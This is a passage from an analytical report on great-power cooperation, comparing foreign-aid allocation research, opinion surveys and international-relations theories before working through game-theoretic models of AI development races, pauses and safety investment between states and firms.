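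The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Canada could believe in the rules while knowing that the United States sometimes broke them. Even a hypocritical commitment can restrain a government a little, because critics can cite it when the government breaks it. That constraint disappears when a government openly claims to serve only itself.

### Who receives aid

Foreign aid is a stricter test of what states want than speeches are, because it costs money and donors have to choose who gets it. If donors cared only about need, a poor country's alliances would not affect the aid it received.

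Alesina and Dollar, in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), compared donors' aid from the early 1970s to the early 1990s with recipients' income, policies, colonial history and votes at the UN. They found that political and strategic considerations mattered as much as need and good policy. A badly run former colony could receive more aid than an equally poor but better run country that no donor had colonised. France favoured its former colonies, Japan favoured countries that voted with it, and the United States gave heavily to Egypt and Israel, while the Nordic countries gave more weight to poverty.

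*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) separates a recipient's need for aid from the donor's interest in giving it. Ten seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries for two-year terms, and taking one makes a country's vote more valuable without making the country poorer. American aid to these countries rose by an average of 59% while they served, with the largest increases in years when the Council mattered most, and fell back when they left.

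Later work gives need more weight. In *Need, Merit, or Self-Interest* (2011), Hoeffler and Outram allowed for lasting differences between donors and between recipients. They attributed 36% of the pattern of aid to need, 16% to donors' self-interest and only 2% to merit, such as democracy or respect for human rights. Lasting differences between donors accounted for most of the rest.

Even aid given according to need may not be altruistic. Bermeo argues in *Aid Allocation and Targeted Development in an Increasingly Connected World* (2017) that rich countries increasingly promote development where poverty abroad is likely to affect them, for example through migration. The Obama administration made the same connection in its remark about destitution.

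China's motives for giving aid look similarly mixed. Dreher, Fuchs, Parks and colleagues, in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), studied Chinese state finance to Africa between 2000 and 2013. Grants and cheap loans depended mainly on foreign policy considerations, including how recipients voted at the UN and whether they recognised Taiwan, while finance on commercial terms depended on economic interests.

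In the earlier period, donors responded to poverty, some of them strongly, but the largest donor also bought influence. The size of the 2025 cuts doesn't show which of these motives has weakened, and which countries still receive aid would be better evidence. If strategically useful countries keep their aid and poor countries of no strategic value lose theirs, concern for the poor has probably lost weight in donors' decisions.

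### Publics and leaders

A government may become more self-interested because its voters have, though surveys give limited support to this idea. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll of more than 20,000 people in 18 countries for the BBC World Service, about 51% said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. This was the first global majority since GlobeScan began asking the question in 2001. The rise came from developing countries, while the share in richer countries had fallen since 2009.

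The figure was 71% in China and 30% in Germany, so the answers probably don't measure equal concern for all people. Some respondents may have been expressing an interest in travel and trade, or pride in their country's growing role.

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden used a more direct measure in *Universalism: Global Evidence* (2025). They asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical money between people close to them and strangers, including foreigners. Responses varied widely within and between countries. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether people have become less universalist.

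A longer series of polls covers the United States. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, has asked since 1974 whether the country should take an active part in world affairs, and its recent polls cover two or three thousand adults. A majority has always said yes, though its size has varied. The wording does not specify who should benefit. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that views of the UN remained broadly favourable.

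Leaders and publics don't always agree about international organisations. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and colleagues compared national public surveys with interviews of about 860 people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. In four of the five countries, the elites had more confidence in international organisations than ordinary citizens did. A politician who attacks these organisations may therefore be moving closer to existing public opinion, and a change of government could sharply change policy without any change in what most people want.

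### Three readings of the same record

Scholars of international relations disagree about what this record means, largely because they start from different views of what drives states.

Realists hold that states seek security and power because no authority protects them. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own. On this view, the United States supported the old order while it gained the most from it, and its motives have not changed as China has grown. Realists would be right if cooperation rose and fell with the balance of power, whichever party governed. The contrast between the 2022 and 2025 strategies is hard for them to explain, since the balance hardly changed in three years. They can answer that both administrations aimed to stay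 ahead of China and differed mostly on matters that affect power less, such as climate policy and aid to Africa.

Institutionalists also assume that states are self-interested, but expect them to cooperate more. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can survive the decline of the power that built them because they make agreements easier to reach and supply information about who is keeping them. This fits well with Kentikelenis and Voeten's finding that up to 2020 only nine states had ever left the IMF, the World Bank or the world trading system, all in the 1950s or 1960s. Institutionalists would also gain support if rivals kept a useful, checkable agreement while their relations got worse. They have more trouble explaining why a government would leave a body that imposes little burden and supplies useful information, as the United States did with the UN's arms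 register.

Constructivists think that ideas and identities shape how states understand their interests. Alexander Wendt made the classic argument in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). The Obama administration counted universal values as a national interest, which matters to constructivists because a government that sees its interests that way may act differently. Evidence for this view would be a state changing its conduct after its ideas changed, while power and threats stayed the same, or a government keeping a promise to its own disadvantage when nobody could punish it for breaking it.

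The American shift of 2025 fits that description better than it fits the other two. But we would also expect it if one domestic coalition had replaced another, each with settled views about whose interests count, even if Americans as a people had not changed.

The usual claim that great powers cooperate less because they have become more selfish depends on something like the constructivist view that states' motives can change. If realists or institutionalists are right, great powers were always selfish, and any decline in cooperation has another cause.

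### The United States, China and Europe

The US government's declared aims narrowed in 2025, and it acted on them by cutting aid and leaving international bodies. But earlier administrations also justified their policies by the national interest, and American aid had always been partly strategic. The evidence supports a shift by one administration, with a precedent in that president's first term, much better than it supports a long decline in Americans' concern for the rest of the world.

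China's record shows no comparable decline, since there is no well-documented period in which Beijing acted on more cosmopolitan motives than it does now. Its leaders' language about humanity has grown more ambitious, while the studies of its finance in Africa found foreign policy and commercial motives. The clearest evidence that Xi means what he says about a shared future would be a commitment that required China to give up something it valued and mainly benefited others.

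In Europe, official language has changed less than spending. The European Union's Global Strategy of 2016 promised "principled pragmatism" and treated Europe's values and interests as inseparable, much as Carney now does for Canada. European leaders still talk this way, but several governments have cut aid while raising military budgets. A government that fears Russia may move money from aid to defence without caring any less about the poor. If fear is the real reason for the cuts, aid should recover when the danger passes.

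## Models in which rivals choose once

A government that comes to care less about people in other countries will not necessarily start to race. That depends on how much it cared before and on what else it stands to lose. This can be checked with the payoff table from the start of the report, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The next two calculations are only illustrations, because they treat these numbers as real amounts, which nobody has measured.

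### Concern for the rival's people

Suppose each government adds its rival's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. A selfish government has a *w* of 0, and one that values the rival's people as much as its own has a *w* of 1. If B shows restraint, A gets 3 + 3*w* by doing the same and 4 by racing, since B then gets nothing for A to add. Restraint is therefore A's better reply when *w* is above 1/3. If B races, A gets 4*w* by showing restraint and 2 + 2*w* by racing, so racing is the better reply until *w* reaches 1.

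The two sides are therefore in a trust game when *w* is between 1/3 and 1. If *w* falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the value of mutual restraint drops from 4.2 to 3.6 while racing alone is still worth 4, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The common claim about selfishness and races depends on something like this having happened. But a fall from 0.2 to 0 would change nothing, because the two sides would already have been racing.

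A fall in *w* makes restraint harder even if *w* stays above 1/3, because each side then needs more trust in the other. A should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 2(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). This threshold is about 11% when *w* is 0.9, 67% when it is 0.5 and 86% when it is 0.4.

### Fear of a common disaster

Now suppose both sides are entirely selfish, but any racing, by one side or both, brings each of them an expected loss of *L* from a common disaster. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *L*. At a loss of 1 it is worth the same as mutual restraint, and at any larger loss it is worth less. With a loss of 1.5 the table becomes:

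| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1.5, B gets 2.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 2.5, B gets −1.5 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

Mutual restraint is again an equilibrium, even though neither side cares about the other. But if B races, A suffers the loss whatever it does, and racing still leaves it 2 better off than restraint. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large the loss is. It would stop being one only if joining a race that B had already started added more than 2 to A's expected loss. Otherwise, restraint is A's better choice only if A believes the chance that B will restrain is above 2/(1 + *L*), which is 80% for a loss of 1.5 and 20% for a loss of 9.

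Fear and concern can also make up for each other. An expected loss of 0.5 is too small to sustain restraint between selfish rivals, but it is enough if *w* is at least 1/7. Restraint would then remain an equilibrium despite the fall in *w* from 0.4 to 0.2.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing at all, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. In the table above, this is correct if B races, since A loses 1.5 whether or not it races, but wrong if B restrains, because then A's own racing creates the danger. The argument therefore applies to a government that thinks its restraint would make no difference to the risk, but not to one that thinks its rival would also hold back.

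### Choosing how careful to be

Real developers decide whether to race and also how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced what became the standard model of that second decision. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

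A team whose enmity towards the others is *e* gets 1 − *e* if one of them succeeds. It does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and it has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, a *μ* of 1 and full enmity, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity drops to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

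The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in a race where *μ* is 2. In such a race, teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by cutting corners.

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
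| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every column where it isn't already zero. Adding teams raises it, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by making its own victory riskier.

Surprisingly, knowledge about capability adds to the danger. A team has a reason to compensate by cutting corners if it knows it is weak, but not if it might equally well be strong. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival just behind it is less careful than one with a comfortable lead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance when they wrote, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

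However, more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a *μ* of 0.5, the risk is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if all capabilities are public.

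Enmity differs from selfishness. A selfish team might not mind losing if it expected the winner to share the profits or leave it alone, and teams that care about everyone can still dread each other's victory. The model therefore supports the claim that hostility makes races more dangerous, but it does not show whether a decline in cosmopolitan principle makes rivals hostile. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest, such as sharing discoveries or merging projects, could appeal to selfish teams too.

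### Luck and small leads

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead makes the chance of winning a race between two states depend on the difference in their scores and on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. State A beats state B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*_A − *k*_B))), where *k* is a state's score and e is about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and over 99% when *m* is 50.

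Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gains a state more when luck matters less to the result. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. If two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In very decisive races with high enmity, the danger from close rivals is the stronger effect, and public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6. So a treaty that requires two powers to reveal how advanced they are could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

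Emery-Xu and colleagues think the first atomic bomb shows the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what building a bomb would take, and they hurried. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so its enmity towards Germany had risen along with its confidence, and the effects of the two can't be separated in this case.

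They also drop the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters, since a state that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution, while the safety of the race depends partly on the other state, so both are less cautious. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, a race in which both sides' safety counts equally has half the safety level of one in which only the winner's counts.

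### Laggards who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, models when a state that is behind will gamble rather than give up or keep working. The race lasts several rounds, but each player responds only to how much the two sides know about the technology, not to past behavior, so neither can punish the other for racing. In each round, a player can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A player that reaches the highest level of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

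In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a close race is the most dangerous kind. In Stafford and colleagues' model, that is true only when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, because the laggard then waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard uses it at once, before it knows how to do so safely. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

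The two models differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with a lower score cannot win. This difference matters to a government that wants to slow a rival by denying it technology, because the policy might leave the rival too far behind to compete, or desperate but still able to.

Safety research can backfire in a similar way. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and each use of the most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is below about 17%, the leader and the laggard both use it. Between 17% and 20% only the laggard waits, and above 20% both wait. Reducing the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements eventually help, and even small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the players would have taken the risk anyway. Higher enmity itself never lowers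 the risk of disaster in this model. Stafford and colleagues always consider the least dangerous equilibrium, so actual rivals could do worse.

### The argument for a trust game

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race. Those people assume that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman reply that a nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack the leading state's data centres or chip factories first. They add that a sudden leap in power large enough to defeat every other army would be very hard to control, and that whoever controlled the system could overthrow the leading state's own government.

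These dangers deter some leaders more than others. A president or general who expected to control the system might not count the concentration of power as a loss, and a Chinese leader has no liberal democracy at home to protect. War and loss of control are better candidates for the common loss *L*.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers just as bad. It takes the smaller risk and builds. It would hold back if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Restraint would also become the safer course if war were as bad as the other outcomes and racing carried more than about an 11% chance of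 it, on top of the risk of losing control.

The paper's payoff table is much more hopeful than its other case, in which rivals need a great deal of trust. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing only 1. As printed, the table gives 2 to a side that restrains alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. The text describes the opposite, so the two numbers are probably swapped. With that correction, A should restrain if it sees more than an 11% chance that B will, so the rivals need hardly any trust.

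Roussel and colleagues say that the model in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* covers both kinds of game, though the title suggests that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They say it also includes what states earn from AI during the race and what they believe about costs and timing. Those earnings could favour racing, because a state that stops early loses income as well as its chance of winning.

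### A threshold for a pause

Roussel and colleagues try to estimate how bad losing control must be for two self-interested states to pause. Each state either races, with a 15% chance that a victory ends in catastrophe, or pauses for maximum safety. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe gives both states a loss of *C*. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states and on technological uncertainty, *σ*, which works like the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness. A pause only slows development, since one state still wins in the end.

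If two equal states both pause, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but winning now carries the 15% risk of losing control. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls to 0.5 when *C* is about 1.59. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.86.

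The formulas in their appendix give these thresholds for two equal states:

| | Pausing is the best reply to a pause above | Pausing is the best reply to racing above |
|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| ***W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1** | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2** | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Both states race below the lower threshold, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the higher threshold, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the thresholds, the states play a trust game. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty makes pausing easier to sustain, even if the states don't care about each other.

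A large enough *C* ends racing altogether here, unlike the common loss in the second illustration. A state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins, so even a unilateral pause makes the world safer.

A gap in capability makes an agreement harder to reach, because the laggard gains more by racing. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 in the first of these settings, mutual pausing requires a *C* of about 2.8. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would pause at any *C*, since it is nearly sure to win anyway, but the laggard would race unless it put *C* at about 3.9 or higher. Roussel and colleagues call this fourth situation, in which only the laggard races, Subversion.

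The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Median estimates for human extinction are often nearer 5%, which would raise the threshold for equal states from 1.59 to about 2.9. The precise figures therefore deserve little confidence, but the model is still a counterexample to the claim that a pause is always against a state's self-interest.

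### Firms that race at a loss

Companies face the same choice between speed and safety with limited staff and computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this choice across an industry. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives.

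The number of firms also matters. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The second illustration gives the same result if the common loss is 3, because mutual racing is then worth −1 to each side but restraining alone is worth −3.

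More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may go partly into safety, so a blanket limit on computing power could reduce safety in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may lead its competitors to slow down, and that all of them can benefit. If so, an executive who asks for regulation while racing may be both sincere and self-interested.

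*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this kind of underinvestment in safety as familiar and focuses on its size. It divides the incentive to race into impatience, danger to others, and the contest itself. A firm that cared about other people would give more weight to the danger to them, but it would be no less impatient.

### What the players believe

Nearly all these models assume that the players agree on how bad a disaster would be. If they disagree, the less worried player can lead both to race. Suppose two equal states, A and B, are in the first setting above, and A thinks *C* is 3 while B thinks it is 1. B's estimate is below the threshold of 1.59, so it races whatever A does. A would have paused with a cautious rival, but its estimate is far below the 8.86 at which it would pause alone, so it races too.

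Agreement about the danger may not be enough either. If both states put *C* at 2, mutual pausing is an equilibrium, but each will pause only if it thinks the other is at least 79% likely to do the same. If they put *C* at 3, the threshold is 48%. A state that privately fears the technology but talks confidently in public, perhaps to please investors or impress an enemy, makes it harder for its rival to believe that a pause is likely enough.

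Mistakes about a rival's capability matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

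Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is growing. Their evidence includes open letters signed by scientists and company heads, American opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new government institutes for AI safety. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and it reflects the views of experts and the public more than those of the few people who would decide on a pause. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the model from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they add that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

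The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, when the officials who choose may bear little of the cost. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections. A president who expects the rewards of a lead before the next election, and a disaster only after leaving office, may put *C* much lower than the country would. The country would then race even if a pause would serve its interests better.

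## Models in which rivals watch and respond

In a game played once, a government that races never faces a response from its rival. Real rivals watch each other for years and can change course, which gives even selfish ones a reason to hold back. The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report can model this if the two sides play it repeatedly and each values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff today. A high *δ* means a side is patient and expects the game to continue.

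Suppose both sides hold back as long as both have always held back, and race forever after any breach. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. A side that breaks it gains 1 in the current round, getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later round, getting 2 instead of 3. The discounted later losses add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is at least 1 when *δ* is at least 0.5. Rivals that patient can therefore sustain restraint even if each cares only about its own payoff.

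They also need to notice a breach quickly. If A can race for *n* rounds before B finds out, restraint holds only if *δ* to the power *n* is at least 0.5. That requires a *δ* of at least about 0.71 when detection takes two rounds and 0.87 when it takes five. B must also threaten a response that it would actually carry out. A threat to race is credible because racing is B's best choice once it expects A to race. A threat to bomb A's laboratories might frighten A more, but A could doubt that B would risk a war.

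If both sides know which round is the last, restraint breaks down. Nobody can punish racing in the last round, so both race in it. Restraint in the round before then earns no reward, so both race there too, and so on back to the start. A technology race with a decisive finish comes close to this case, because the winner may be able to ignore what the loser does next. Repetition therefore helps least when the winner's advantage is greatest. Even without a known last round, racing in every round is an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

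Repetition also changes how much concern for the other side matters. In a single round, lowering *w*, the weight each side gives its rival's payoff, from 0.2 to 0 makes no difference. Under the grim trigger, restraint requires patience, *δ*, of at least (1 − 3*w*)/(2 − 2*w*), so the same change raises the required *δ* from 0.25 to 0.5. A small loss of concern could therefore end restraint between rivals who were barely patient enough to maintain it.

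### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) applies this reasoning to two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total development so far. Development costs nothing, so only danger gives a firm a reason to slow down.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which is slower than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms risk a shared disaster that would end their profits forever. The hazard is the rate at which this disaster tends to arrive. If the firms pause, systems already past the threshold remain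 dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. Two firms that both start at the threshold can race, or they can pace, which means developing at speed *g* so that they never pass the threshold.

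The main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, and it compares two plans. Under the racing plan, each firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader chooses its best response, and two level firms pace when they are at the threshold. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value it actually has.

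| Effective hazard | Racing plan | Pacing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | An equilibrium | Firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| From there up to (1 − *g*)*α* | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

### Three levels of danger

Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, and the hazard does not depend on how far the leader is past the threshold. The effective hazard then equals the actual hazard, and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Measured in multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, the payoff is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 if the firms pace together and 1/(2 + hazard) if they race together.

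| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one time unit of racing | Both pace | Both race | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.370 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing how fast expected profits grow when both firms pace and when both race. If both pace, profits grow at 0.5 with no danger. If both race, profits grow at 1 until a disaster ends them, so expected profits grow at 1 minus the hazard. Both firms therefore do better by racing when the hazard is below 0.5. This is true at any discount rate, because the faster-growing stream of profit is worth more to patient and impatient firms alike. But patience does favour pacing if the hazard rises as the leader moves further past the threshold.

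At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing, and a merger of the two would also race, so they are not in a coordination trap. They prefer this even though a disaster would arrive after about 3.3 time units on average. Other people, who would share the disaster but not the profits, might strongly disagree. Permanent pacing is impossible because either firm can secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever the other does. The firms might still slow down at times, because the proof that every equilibrium is all-out racing requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to more than 5 with these profit rates, and here they add up to 3.3.

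At 0.7 both firms would rather pace but may end up racing, which is the coordination trap. If strategies can depend on the past, the firms can avoid the trap with a grim trigger, under which both pace, but both race forever if either departs from the plan. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

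Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3 then allows pacing, and at 0.7 the racing plan is no longer an equilibrium, although neither firm has become less selfish. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance past the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

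Fiercer competition can also make pacing easier to sustain. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.8, each firm's progress mostly cancels the other's, and the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The firms then earn little when both race, so they give up little when both slow down. The upper cutoff stays at 1, so they could still get stuck in a race.

### Why slowing down alone fails

A firm on the safety threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, can slow to the speed of safety or keep racing. If it slows, its own progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 and the rival's progress lowers it at the same rate, so its profit stays constant. If it keeps racing, its expected profit grows at a rate of 1 minus the hazard. Slowing down is better only when the hazard is above 1, which is the upper cutoff.

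Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units, and both then race. At a hazard of 0.7, the leader's payoff is 0.354 if it paces first and 0.370 if it races at once. At a hazard of 1.2, the payoff is 0.322 for pacing first and 0.313 for racing at once. The differences are small because the slowdown is short, but a profit-maximising firm would still race at once in the first case and pace in the second.

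Two firms that are level have even less reason to slow down alone. If one slows and the other races, the racing firm determines how far capability has outrun safety, so the slower firm loses profit without making anyone safer. This is also true at a hazard of 1.2, where always racing stops being an equilibrium because a firm that got ahead would want to slow down, so its rival cannot believe that it would always race.

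In the middle range, slowing down benefits a firm only if its rival slows down in response. A firm's public promise to slow down might help, but only if it changes what the rival does.

Selfish restraint may also fail simply because the firms start too late. Once two level firms have passed the threshold, they have to pause completely until safety catches up, and they remain in danger during the pause while their profits stay flat. At a hazard of 0.7, pausing is better than continuing to race only if they are within about 0.035 of the threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in 0.07 time units. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.093. Beyond that limit, both firms would do better to keep racing, even if each were certain that the other would pause. A constant hazard makes this problem especially severe because going further past the threshold doesn't increase the danger at any given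 moment.

### Hidden progress

In the models so far, each firm sees everything the other does. In practice, a firm may use a system internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, *L*, between developing a system and releasing it. Only released systems earn money, cause danger or become visible to the rival.

Suppose one firm secretly starts racing while the other keeps pacing until it finds out, and then both race forever. By that time the cheat has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it never loses. At a hazard of 0.7, cheating is worth:

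(1 − *x*)/2.2 + *x*/2.7, where *x* = e^(−2.2*L*)

The first term covers the period before the rival reacts. The cheat's profits grow at 1.5 in this period, but discounting at 3 and the hazard of 0.7 make their value fall at 2.2. Once both firms are racing, profits grow at only 1 and their value falls at 2.7. Cheating and pacing are both worth 0.4 when *x* is 0.648, which makes *L* about 0.197. Pacing therefore lasts only if the rival discovers a hidden lead within about 0.2 time units.

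If the time unit were a year, this would be about ten weeks. But nobody has calibrated the model, and a discount rate of 3 per year would mean that a firm values next year's profit at only 5% of this year's. With a discount rate of 2, the longest workable delay rises from 0.20 to 0.32, because patient firms care more about the race that follows. The delay also depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
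|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

Below 0.5, quick detection doesn't help because the firms prefer to race anyway. Monitoring matters most in the middle range, where a small delay in detection can decide whether an agreement holds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this delay could be shortened by outside evaluators working inside a firm, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. This would be in the firms' interest, since each gains if the other can see that it is pacing.

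When development is hidden, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every level of danger, even above 1, partly because this version of the model uses a looser definition of equilibrium that does not require every threat to be believable. The model also assumes that only released systems are dangerous, which seems doubtful because a powerful system could cause harm while its developer is still testing it. A delay would then hide danger as well as progress from the rival.

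### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop but never restart. In this model, danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a certain ceiling. At the ceiling, a firm would want to stop even if its rival stayed where it was. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will stop immediately. The result extends to more than two firms if they can all see one another.

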